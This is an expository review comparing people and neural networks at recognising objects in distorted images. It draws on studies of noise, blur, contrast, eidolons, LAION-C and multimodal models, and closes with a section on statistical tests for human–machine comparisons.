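People's threshold of 0.255 corresponds to a photograph about a third as strong as the noise (0.255/0.745 = 0.34), and the networks' threshold of 0.535 to one slightly stronger than the noise (0.535/0.465 = 1.15). The networks therefore needed a ratio of photograph to noise about 3.4 times as high as people did. In phase-scrambled noise, they needed a ratio only about 1.75 times as high.

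The size of the human lead depended heavily on the kind of noise. People did worse with the cloudy, phase-scrambled noise, whereas seven of the eight networks did worse with Gaussian noise. The networks' result surprised Jang and colleagues. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so averaging over a small neighbourhood should cancel much of it and leave the object visible. Networks trained on clean images evidently did not do this averaging well.

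These networks did not clearly outperform people at any noise level. They matched people on noise-free images, but most lost accuracy steeply as r fell from 0.6 to 0.4, while people were much less affected.

Dodge and Karam's studies agree that people recognize distorted images better than networks trained on clean ones. In a preliminary test, people still did well at a noise standard deviation of 100, so the researchers extended the range to 200. In their first study, people and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs of dogs, but people were far more accurate on noisy ones. However, the participants had some help, since they could call up sample photographs of each breed while deciding. They also took a median of six seconds per clean image in the warm-up test.

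The second study removed the extra viewing time by showing each image for only 100 ms. People averaged 99.3% on clean images, almost exactly the same as the networks, and again did much better than the clean-trained networks on noisy or blurred images. Long viewing therefore can't fully explain people's advantage. The two studies don't show how much it contributed, because the second also used much easier categories.

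### Blur, contrast and other distortions

In Dodge and Karam's first study, people were more accurate than the networks under both blur and noise. Human accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while network accuracy fell faster with noise.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* tested the widest range of distortions. Its three ready-made networks did about as well as people on two mild changes, removing colour and replacing each colour with its opposite at the same brightness. People were more accurate on all the other distortions. The study reports a small margin for low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, which gives every picture the same average mix of coarse and fine detail, and a larger one for uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three kinds of eidolon.

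With eidolons, people's lead over the networks varied with distortion strength but never reversed. In the 2017 data for eidolon I, people and networks were about equally accurate at the mildest levels and at the strongest, where both were guessing. People were far more accurate in between. The gap was widest at a reach of 8, where people averaged 75.3% and the three networks 38.3%.

In these early studies, low contrast was the only distortion for which a network trained on clean images beat people when the distortion was strong. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between about 91% and 94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet did worse than people, but VGG-16 kept up and was more accurate than people at 3% and 1% contrast.

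This result depended on the file format. Switching from JPEG to PNG raised VGG-16's average in the contrast experiment by 8.8 points, about three times as much as it raised people's, and the gains were largest at low contrast. A comparison based only on the JPEG files would have overstated people's performance relative to VGG-16's. The choice of network also matters, since Geirhos and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion about contrast if they had tested only AlexNet.

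### Training on the distortion

The networks discussed so far were trained on clean photographs and then tested on distortions that were rare or absent in their training. Training networks on distorted images improved their performance greatly, but how much it closed the gap with people varied between studies.

In Dodge and Karam's first study, fine-tuned networks did better than the originals but still fell well short of people. In the second, fine-tuning brought networks close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion, though people remained more accurate at the strongest levels. The best network was ResNet-50 for noise and VGG16 for blur.

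That remaining lead is fairly reliable. The testing procedure favours people only at the milder levels of distortion, because every image appeared first at its strongest level, and each person and network had one attempt at it there.

The 2018 study also trained a separate network from scratch on each distortion. Each network was a ResNet-50 with sixteen outputs, trained on all the distortion strengths that were later tested. The table compares accuracy at one intermediate level of each distortion, with figures from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*.

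| Test images | People | Network trained on clean colour photographs | Network trained on the same distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 86.6% | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| 5% contrast | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Low-pass (7 pixels) and high-pass (0.7 pixels) | 49–50% | 19–21% | 78–93% |
| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| Phase noise, 90 degrees | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Rotation, 90 degrees | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |

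On undistorted colour photographs, people scored 88.5% and the clean-trained network 96.7%. In every row of the table except greyscale, people beat the clean-trained network by at least 28 points and lost to the specialised network by at least ten. Under uniform noise, the clean-trained network performed at chance level, while the specialised network beat people by nearly 35 points. A standard network can evidently learn to recognise heavily distorted objects, but training on clean images did not teach it to.

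Some of the gaps in the middle column are larger than those between the ready-made networks and people. At low contrast, the ready-made networks were only slightly behind people, whereas this ResNet-50 was 34 points behind. This may be because it had trained on about a fifth as many photographs.

The amount of training data may also explain why Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks did so much worse. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but they were fine-tuned on 250 photographs in the first study and 200 in the second. The 2018 networks were trained on roughly a quarter of a million.

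Jang and colleagues object that the 2018 study used the same photographs for training and testing. A network that has memorised a picture of one truck may recognise it under noise without having learned much about trucks in general. The size of the machine lead in the last column is therefore open to doubt.

They answered the objection for noise by taking a VGG-19 already trained on ImageNet and training it further on 20,800 photographs from their sixteen categories. Some photographs were clean, and the others had Gaussian or phase-scrambled noise, with r from 0.2 to 0.99. They then tested the network on the 800 photographs that people had seen, none of which were in its training set. Its thresholds were better than those of all 20 people for both kinds of noise. Like people, it did better with Gaussian noise than with phase-scrambled noise, whereas most networks trained on clean images showed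 the reverse.

When Jang and colleagues trained the network at a single noise level, it improved on noisy images but got worse on clean ones. Combining clean images with noisy ones at r = 0.2 worked best. At r = 0.1 the task became too hard, and the network learned less.

They also traced where in the network the improvement arose. For each layer of VGG-19, they compared the activity produced by a clean photograph with that produced by the same photograph in noise, and found the value of r at which the two patterns reached a correlation of 0.5. In the clean-trained network, this value rose by about 0.008 per layer under Gaussian noise, so the disturbance grew slightly from layer to layer. After noise training, the value fell by about 0.017 per layer, so later layers reduced the disturbance passed on by earlier ones. The first few layers hardly changed. The network seems to have learned to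 combine signals over larger areas of the picture, so that independent noise can cancel out.

By 2021, people no longer outperformed networks on images from a camera with a known and constant kind of noise, provided that the operator had enough labelled images and trained the network on that noise. However, cameras do not always produce the distortion that their operators planned for.

### Whether the training carries over

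*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* found that training a network on one distortion mostly did not help it recognise images with another. The most striking example involves uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white. The network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on uniform noise but 6.2%, which is chance level, on salt-and-pepper noise. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on that noise and 10.2% on uniform noise. The researchers did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise but, based on informal comparisons, expected them to do about as well as on uniform noise.

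A network trained only on images with uniform noise classified just 8.1% of clean colour photographs correctly. A network trained on both these noisy images and clean colour photographs scored 97.9% on clean images and 84.6% on uniform noise, although it also trained for twice as long. It still scored only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained one network on every condition in the experiment except uniform noise, and another on every condition except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on all eight conditions they had trained on, but on the missing one, the first scored 11.0% and the second 13.6%. The first network failed on uniform noise even though it had trained on salt-and-pepper noise, the most similar distortion.

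In a few cases, training on one distortion improved accuracy on another. For example, training on uniform noise raised accuracy at 5% contrast from 13.1% to 29.0%. But all the photographs in the noise series had been reduced to 30% contrast, so that network had in a sense trained on low contrast too.

Jang and colleagues got a more encouraging result on nearly the same test. Their networks trained on Gaussian noise did well on salt-and-pepper noise, clearly better than networks trained on clean images. Training on phase-scrambled noise helped with high-pass filtered images but made blurred images somewhat harder to recognize. Training on both kinds of noise still helped with high-pass filtered images and no longer made blurred ones harder.

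The two studies conflict on whether training on one kind of noise prepares a network for another, and neither establishes why. The difference may come from their starting points, since Jang and colleagues began with a network already trained to distinguish 1,000 categories, while the 2018 networks began with random weights. A network that already has good features for recognising objects may only need to make them less sensitive to noise, while one that learns everything from noisy images can build its features around that particular noise. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in network design and in the kind of noise they trained on. Clean photographs in the training mix can't explain the conflict, because the 2018 network that had them also failed.

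Jang and colleagues then collected 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather, such as rain, snow or fog, and 102 of vehicles in clear conditions. A version of VGG-19 that they had trained with noise on all 1,000 ImageNet categories did as well as the standard network on the clear photographs and better on the others. The advantage was statistically significant for photographs that human raters had judged to contain moderate or strong noise. The test was small, covered eight types of vehicle, and did not compare either network with people. It does show that training with artificial noise can help prepare a network for conditions in which labelled photographs are scarce.

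Training on blurred images also seems to help. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained three versions of each of eight network designs. One version was trained only on clear images, and the "weak-blur" version was trained on mostly clear images and some blurred ones. The "strong-blur" version was trained on images with blur widths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels in equal proportions, so only one image in five was fully clear.

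The networks were tested on ImageNet-C, which has 19 types of degradation at five strengths. Training with blurred images improved accuracy on most of them, including several kinds of noise and compression as well as other kinds of blur. The improvement on noise is more surprising than the improvement on other blurs, because noise and blur are so different.

Jang and Tong propose that a network trained only on sharp pictures can come to depend on fine detail, because fine detail is always there. Blur removes this detail and noise corrupts it, so the dependence makes the network fragile to both. To check this, they showed the networks striped patterns of different widths and recorded which produced the strongest responses. Networks trained on clear images responded most to fine stripes, while those trained on strongly blurred images responded most to the coarsest, which survive both blur and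 pixel noise fairly well.

This suggests a rough rule that training on one distortion helps with another if both damage the same kind of information. The rule fits the gain on high-pass images less well. It also doesn't explain why the 2018 networks failed to generalize from one type of pixel noise to another, so it is at best a partial explanation.

### Whether people learned it too

If networks become robust by practising on bad images, perhaps people did as well.

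Jang and Tong argue that people get far more practice with blur than they notice. Only the centre of the visual field is sharp, and objects nearer or farther than the one a person is looking at are often out of focus. The weak-blur training imitates this lack of focus, and the strong-blur training was inspired by the loss of resolution towards the edge of vision. ImageNet images contain little of either kind of blur. Strong-blur networks also became more like people in some other ways. They relied more on an object's overall shape, and their internal activity better matched recordings from early visual areas in human and monkey brains.

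Noise training had a similar effect in Jang and colleagues' experiments. They had 20 further people watch each of the 800 photographs emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and stop the display once they could name the object. The noise-trained network's thresholds for individual photographs correlated with people's at 0.53, up from 0.24 for a network trained only on clean images. Thresholds from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so the network still matched people much less closely than the two halves matched each other.

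These results show that exposure is enough to make a network more robust and somewhat more humanlike. People may have acquired their robustness differently, because evolution could have built much of it in.

Eidolons are the best evidence against the idea that people outperform networks simply because they have seen more distorted images. People had hardly ever seen eidolons, yet did far better on them than the networks. Practice with blur, rain and dim light may still carry over to eidolons. Training networks on everyday distortions and then trying them on eidolons would test this directly. The 2018 study could have come close to such a test, but it left eidolons out of its training experiments because generating enough of them would have taken too long.

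## Models trained on web-scale data against people

Training on poor-quality images makes networks more robust, and the web contains many such images. By 2021 researchers could test networks trained on hundreds of millions of images, compared with 1.2 million in ImageNet. That year, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat people on most kinds of distorted image. In 2025 Li and colleagues reported similar results for distortions that the models had probably not been trained on. However, the models' advantage varies enormously between distortions, and some of it may come from using the background rather than the object.

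### The 2021 benchmark

Geirhos and colleagues compiled 17 sets of images. Twelve use the distortions of the 2018 experiments, such as noise, blur and eidolons. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge-filtered pictures, photographs in the style of a painting, and "cue conflict" images, in which an object's shape and texture belong to different categories. The researchers collected new human answers because the 2018 experiments had shown different images to different people. Ninety people took part, four for each of the twelve older distortions and five to ten for each of the other sets.

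Of the 52 models, 24 were standard networks trained on ImageNet, and only four were trained on web-scale data. Each model's score is its average accuracy over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | About 1 million | 70.6% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% |
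| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | About 1 million | 43.4% |

ViT stands for vision transformer, a design that cuts a picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The ViT-L trained on 14 million images beat the human average, and Noisy Student beat it by a wide margin. If anything, the scoring rules probably helped people, because they leave out the easiest level of each distortion, where machines usually lead, and every level at which people averaged below 20% accuracy. The levels below 20% include the faintest contrasts, on which VGG-16 had beaten people in 2017.

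Models were ahead on 12 of the 17 sets. People kept their lead on sketches, silhouettes, edge-filtered pictures, cue conflict images and low-pass filtered images. Most of these images have misleading texture or little fine texture, which suggests that people were better at recognising objects by shape. The painted photographs don't fit this explanation, because models led on them even though their texture is also misleading.

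The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same design, and the one trained on 940 million images scored 12 points higher. But a ViT-L trained only on ImageNet came within 0.2 points of CLIP, so a model could do well without web-scale data.

Altered training images helped as well. SimCLR trains a network without labels, using cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of each picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained this way scored 59.6%, and a version four times as wide scored 67.7%, the same as the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images. Geirhos and colleagues compared these with networks that Katherine Hermann and her collaborators had trained with labels on the same kinds of altered copies, and the networks trained with labels did just as well. The gains were largest on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, although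 SimCLR's copies included neither uniform noise nor high-pass filtering.

The researchers also tried to find out what made CLIP robust. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not make it more robust. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer also did poorly. CLIP's training method seems to help only with the right network design.

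### Clear images and heavy blur

Xu and colleagues plotted accuracy curves for 31 models against the human answers from 2021. Models were usually more accurate on nearly clear images, but people were often more accurate under severe low-pass filtering, a change that the average over 17 sets does not show. For high-pass filtering and low contrast, the order at severe levels was largely the same as at milder ones. Human accuracy also varied less across distortion types than model accuracy did.

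The result for blur agrees with the 2021 benchmark but does not independently confirm it, because both analyses rely on the same four people. Also, most of the 31 models had trained only on ImageNet. Nine, including the CLIP models, were vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text.

People's lead on blur is still surprising, because blur is so common on the web. One possible reason is that most blurred pictures online are only slightly blurred. A blur of 10 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide leaves little more than coloured blobs, and few people would post such a picture. But people get constant practice with heavy blur, because they see it away from the centre of their gaze. If this explanation is right, how familiar a distortion is to a model depends on its strength in the web images as well as on whether it appears there.

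The human lead does not extend to every distortion of spatial frequencies. In *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) report that many recent models outperform people under frequency noise. They credit larger datasets, larger models, training on pictures with text, and altered training images. Their conference abstract gives no accuracies, so the size of the models' lead is unclear.

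### Distortions that are rare on the web

A web-scale model may score well on noisy photographs only because it was trained on similar ones. Li and colleagues designed the six distortions in their LAION-C test set to rule that out.

| Distortion | Effect | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
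| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% of the width |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers it with 16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
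| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a 14 × 14 grid | ±50 | ±150 to 255 |

To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, the researchers measured how far the images were from those in LAION, the web collection. They used the Fréchet Inception distance, which extracts features from each image with a neural network and compares the features of two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for the older ImageNet-C. They found that models' accuracy on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while their scores on LAION-C were lower and more spread out.

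The distance is better evidence than the low scores that the images were unfamiliar to the models, because a familiar kind of image can still be hard. A photograph with nine tenths of the object covered would be hard even for a model trained on thousands like it. The web may contain such pictures, since it has photo mosaics and glitch art, but the two measures make it unlikely that the models were trained on many of them.

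Li and colleagues started with a larger pool of distortions and discarded the simpler ones because current models handled them too well. Choosing distortions partly because models struggle with them should favour people, so a machine lead on the remaining six is more convincing.

The researchers applied every distortion at every level to 273 photographs from each of sixteen categories, producing 131,040 images. They removed by hand any photograph that showed objects from two categories. They tested 58 models, and 19 students gave 11,400 answers after practising on different distortions. Each student did ten blocks of 60 images, and each set of five blocks used a single distortion. So each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, and about six students saw each distortion.

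### Who leads on each distortion

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA02 is a large vision transformer. "Best model" is the highest score among the 16 image classifiers for which Li and colleagues list results by distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA02 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
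| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% | 70.5% |

On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best person and the best model were within five points of each other. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, people beat every model. The best model beat the best person on the remaining distortions, by 18 points on Stickers, 35 on Luminance Checkerboard and 41 on Geometric Shapes.

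The "best person" is probably more than one person, since nobody seems to have seen all six distortions. The best model also changes from row to row, and choosing the top scorer separately for each row favors the side with more candidates. Comparing EVA02 with the average person avoids most of this problem. EVA02 scored higher on all six distortions, by 3 points on Mosaic and 42 on Geometric Shapes.

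EVA02's overall lead of 20 points depends heavily on the choice of distortions. It led the average person by 8 points across Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, but by 31 points across the other three.

Older kinds of network still score below people. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, and none of the convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet scored above 33.2%. Web-scale training does not guarantee a good score either. A smaller vision transformer trained on LAION's two billion images averaged 36.4%, more than ten points below the average person. EVA02 itself was trained on about 38 million images, but it learned partly by reproducing the features of a CLIP-type model, so it may have benefited indirectly from web-scale data.

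### How much information the distortions leave

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions had removed the information needed to identify the object. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a very large vision transformer already trained on LAION, on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. They made these images from ImageNet's training photographs, so the model had not trained on the test photographs.

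| Distortion | Average before | Average after | Strongest level before | Strongest level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 56.6% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | – | – |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | – | – |

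The blanks mark results whose reported figures conflict. Li and colleagues list accuracy before fine-tuning at each level, and these accuracies average 12.3% for Geometric Shapes and 45.4% for Stickers, but their summary gives 64.4% and 24.6%. One set must be wrong, so the results for these two distortions deserve more caution than the rest.

With the strongest Vertical Lines distortion, ViT-H classified fewer than one in five images correctly before fine-tuning and nine in ten afterwards. This is the clearest evidence of how much information remained in the distorted images that people and models without fine-tuning had failed to use. Accuracy on undistorted images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

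The fine-tuned scores set a minimum for the information left in the images, since better training might extract more. Li and colleagues suspect that only the strongest Mosaic and Stickers images may be too damaged. They also think the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people would not use. High accuracy after fine-tuning therefore shows that an image still contains clues to the right answer, but not that the object is still visible in it.

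Large gains from fine-tuning also support the claim that the distortions were new, because fine-tuning would add little if web training had already covered them. The evidence is weakest for Luminance Checkerboard, where ViT-H had little room to improve. Its training data may have included similar patterns of light and shade, or its design may suit the task. Li and colleagues suggest that processing images in patches helps a vision transformer handle light and dark regions separately.

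### What the models may be using

The models' lead over people on Stickers and Geometric Shapes is the hardest to attribute to better object recognition. At the strongest level, stickers covered an average of 91.6% of the object and geometric shapes 93.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the parts of the background that were still visible.

Background clues are especially useful when there are only sixteen broad categories. A few patches of blue water make "boat" or "fish" much more likely than "chair", but would not help much in telling one species of fish from another. People could see the same patches, but they may be worse at combining scattered fragments or may look mainly for the object.

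Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by pasting the objects onto unrelated backgrounds and checking whether the models still outperform people, or by removing the objects and measuring how often the models still give the "right" answer.

Using the background can make a model right more often, for example when it has learned that a harbour camera mostly records boats on water. It becomes a problem when the unusual cases are the ones that matter, such as a dog on a motorway. For that kind of work, the results on Stickers and Geometric Shapes probably overstate what the models can do.

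Another explanation is masked image modelling, a training method that hides parts of each picture and makes the network predict what is missing. EVA02 was trained this way, and Li and colleagues suggest that the method may help with covered objects. Results for BEiT-v2, which was also trained this way, are mixed. Its large version scored 43.8% on Stickers, well above the average person, but 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, well below the average person. If those figures are right, learning to fill in hidden patches does not prepare a network for every kind of covering.

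The models' lead over people on LAION-C is impressive evidence of how they handle unexpected distortions. It is much weaker evidence of how they handle fog, darkness or a dirty lens, because ordinary cameras don't produce mosaics of tiny photographs or thousands of stickers.

### Multimodal models

Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that accept text and images, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model classified 48,000 LAION-C images. The researchers gave each model a list of the sixteen categories with examples and told it to guess if it was unsure.

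| Distortion | Average person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Average | 47.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

Both models beat the average person overall, but they trailed people on Mosaic and Glitched and were well behind EVA02. They made some mistakes that a person probably would not. Shown a piece of fruit rebuilt from small pictures, GPT-4o answered "butterfly" because it took many of the small pictures to be butterflies. Both models also beat people on Geometric Shapes and Stickers, so the machine lead there is less likely to come from an error in the tables.

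These models date from 2024, and their successors may do much better. Tests from 2026 that compare current multimodal models with people at naming distorted objects are hard to find and may not exist. The closest tests use different tasks. In *DistortBench* (2026), people and models had to identify the distortion, not the object. A majority vote of three people was right for all 7 images with Gaussian blur but for only 6 of 16 with white noise. People recognise objects in noise rather well, so naming a distortion is evidently a different skill from recognising objects despite it.

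*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested about 25 models on tasks such as reading text and charts, at five levels of blur, noise, compression and occlusion. For most of them, blur and occlusion reduced multiple-choice accuracy to chance. Recent models still seem to fail at such tasks under strong blur, but without human scores we can't tell whether people would have tolerated more distortion.

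Newer models are not necessarily better at visual recognition. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) studied Gestalt grouping, which means perceiving separate parts of a picture as a whole. GPT-5.5 scored 76.2% and the older GPT-5 scored 78.5%, but the uncertainty is large enough that either model could be better.

Researchers could compare a current model with people on the 2021 benchmark without recruiting new volunteers, because Geirhos and colleagues published the human answers along with the images. But these images have been online for five years, so the model may have trained on them.

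## Testing which side leads at one distortion level

EVA02 leads the average person by 3 points on the Mosaic images of LAION-C, but that average comes from only about six students, and six others might have beaten the model. A lead can also depend on which photographs the researchers used or which model they picked. A statistical test estimates how easily chance in one of these choices could have produced the lead.

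The choice of test depends on what the lead should hold for, so a researcher has to decide that first. This decision sets the unit of analysis, meaning what the test counts as one independent observation.

| The lead should hold for | Unit of analysis | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| These images, people and machines only | None | Counting |
| New images | Image | McNemar's test |
| New people | Person | t-test on each person's accuracy |
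| New models | Model | t-test or Mann-Whitney test on each model's accuracy |
| New images and new people | Both | Bootstrap that resamples both |

The first row needs no test, because if people got more of these images right than the machine did, they were better on them. Every other row is a claim about something outside the experiment, such as new images or new people, and the data can support it only if the experiment included enough examples of that kind. A study with 10,000 images and two people gives plenty of evidence about new images but hardly any about new people.

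### New images

In an invented example, five people and a machine classify the same 200 photographs at one noise level. The people's majority vote is right on 156 images (78%), and the machine is right on 140 (70%).

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 126 | 30 | 156 |
| Vote wrong | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

On 156 of the images, both sides are right or both are wrong, which favours neither. McNemar's test uses only the other 44. If neither side were better, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin, and the people would win about 22. They won 30. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is:

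χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 5.82

The p-value is about 0.016, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time if neither side were better. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly gives 0.023. The exact calculation is safer when the two sides differ on only a few images.

A test of two proportions makes no use of the pairing. It treats the data as 156 successes in one set of 200 images and 140 in another:

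z = (0.78 − 0.70) / √(0.74 × 0.26 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 1.82

Here 0.74 is the average of the two accuracies. The p-value is about 0.07, so the difference between the same two accuracies is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold with the other test but not with this one.

The difference arises because some images are harder than others. The unpaired test has to allow for the chance that one side got an easier set of photographs, which can't happen when both sides judge the same 200. In the example, the vote and the machine tend to succeed on the same images. Exactly one of them is right on 44 images, compared with about 78 if their successes were unrelated. Accounting for this overlap reduces the standard error of the gap from 4.4 points to 3.3.

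Pairing can make a result less significant. Suppose the vote alone was right on 60 images and the machine alone on 44, with the totals still 156 and 140. Then χ² would be 2.46 and p about 0.12, which is weaker than the unpaired result. The paired test would still be correct, because the gap varies more when the two sides fail on different images.

Both tests assume that the images are independent examples of the kind of image being studied. For example, 200 frames from one video contain far less information than 200 separate photographs.

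Neither result extends to new people, because both tests treat the vote as a single fixed classifier. Five other people would have produced a different vote, and the table does not show how different. Testing more images, even 20,000, would show almost exactly how these five people compare with the machine, but would not show how anyone else does.

### New people

To generalise to new people, a researcher needs each person's own accuracy. Suppose the five people scored 68%, 71%, 74%, 76% and 81%. Their average is 74%, four points below their vote, because voting cancels some individual errors. A one-sample t-test compares that average with the machine's 70%:

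t = (average − machine) / (s / √n) = (74 − 70) / (4.95 / √5) = 1.81

Here n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of their accuracies. The test has n − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information there is about the spread, and the p-value is about 0.15. So there is fairly good evidence that these five people's vote would beat the machine on new images, but only weak evidence that people in general would beat it on these images.

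The t-test assumes that the people are an independent sample from the population of interest and that their accuracies roughly follow a bell curve. The second assumption matters most when there are few people or when accuracies are close to 100%. If each person saw different images, a paired t-test with people as the units is better. It subtracts the machine's accuracy on each person's images from that person's accuracy, then tests whether the average difference is zero.

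Error bars that show the full range across participants, as in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, can mislead here. The machine's 70% in the example lies inside the human range of 68% to 81%, but the two sides are not necessarily tied. Adding participants never narrows the range, but it usually shrinks the standard error of the average. With enough participants, the human average could differ clearly from a machine score well inside the range.

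The Mann-Whitney test compares two groups of scores by rank. It counts the person-machine pairs in which the person scored higher. Five people and five machines make 25 pairs. If the two groups came from the same distribution, the person would score higher in about half of them. The scores must be independent, but they don't have to follow a bell curve, and one extreme score can't dominate the result.

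The test can't produce strong evidence from small groups. Even if every person beats every machine, the two-sided p-value is 0.008 with five on each side, 0.03 with four, and 0.10 with three. With five people and one machine, it can't be lower than 0.33. The test also ignores the size of the lead, as other rank-based tests do.

### New people and new images together

A lead that should hold for both needs a method that allows for both kinds of chance. One option is a two-way bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment:

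1. Draw five people at random from the original five, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 200 images from the original 200 in the same way.
3. Find the drawn people's average accuracy on the drawn images, and subtract the machine's accuracy on those images.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the lead. If it excludes zero, the lead probably isn't due to the choice of people and images. The interval is generally wider than one that accounts for the choice of people alone or images alone. If the choice of people contributes a standard error of 2.2 points and the choice of images contributes 3, the combined standard error is roughly √(2.2² + 3²) = 3.7 points, so chance could easily produce a lead of 4 points.

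The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population, so it doesn't need to assume a bell curve, but five people represent a population poorly. Resampling them can produce only 126 different sets of five, and the method understates the variance between people by about a fifth. It also works best when everyone has seen every image. If each person saw only a few, many of the resampled pairs of person and image have no response. A mixed model, which estimates the variation between people and between images separately, then works better.

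### Why a machine has no spread of its own

A trained network with frozen weights normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, so five runs on the 200 photographs would each score 70%. Those runs have no variance and don't count as five participants, so the t-test uses the machine's score as a fixed number.

Forgetting this can produce a significant result that the data don't support. The five people gave 1,000 answers and got 740 right. If a researcher copies the machine's 200 answers five times to match that total, the machine gets 700 right out of 1,000. A test of two proportions then gives z = 1.99 and p = 0.046, whereas the p-value was 0.15 with people as the units. The copies added no information, and the 1,000 human answers still came from only five people looking at 200 images.

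Researchers can get real variation in machine accuracy by retraining the network from different random starting weights, testing several network designs, or scoring the network on different samples of images. A "±" after a machine's accuracy could describe the spread across any of these, so it is hard to interpret unless researchers report which one they varied.

### The ImageNet-16H data

The ImageNet-16H data set has enough people and images to show how these choices matter in practice. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues made it from 1,200 photographs, 75 in each of sixteen categories. They added phase noise to each photograph at four widths, producing 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 images, giving 28,997 answers, or about six per image.

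The machines were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet152 and DenseNet161, all pretrained on ImageNet. Steyvers and colleagues used four versions of each network: one without fine-tuning on noisy images, and three fine-tuned for part of a pass through those images, one full pass, and ten passes. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (2023) describes the partial pass as half a pass. It also labels the lowest noise level "none", which is misleading because those images have phase noise of width 80 degrees.

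The accuracies below come from error rates in Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. Both networks are fine-tuned.

| Phase noise (degrees) | People | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| 110 | 77.0% | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| 125 | 60.2% | 77.9% | 72.9% |

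People's accuracy falls by 30 points from the lowest noise to the highest, VGG-19's by 11 and GoogLeNet's by 13. By linear interpolation between the levels, people's accuracy crosses VGG-19's at about 86 degrees and GoogLeNet's at about 102.

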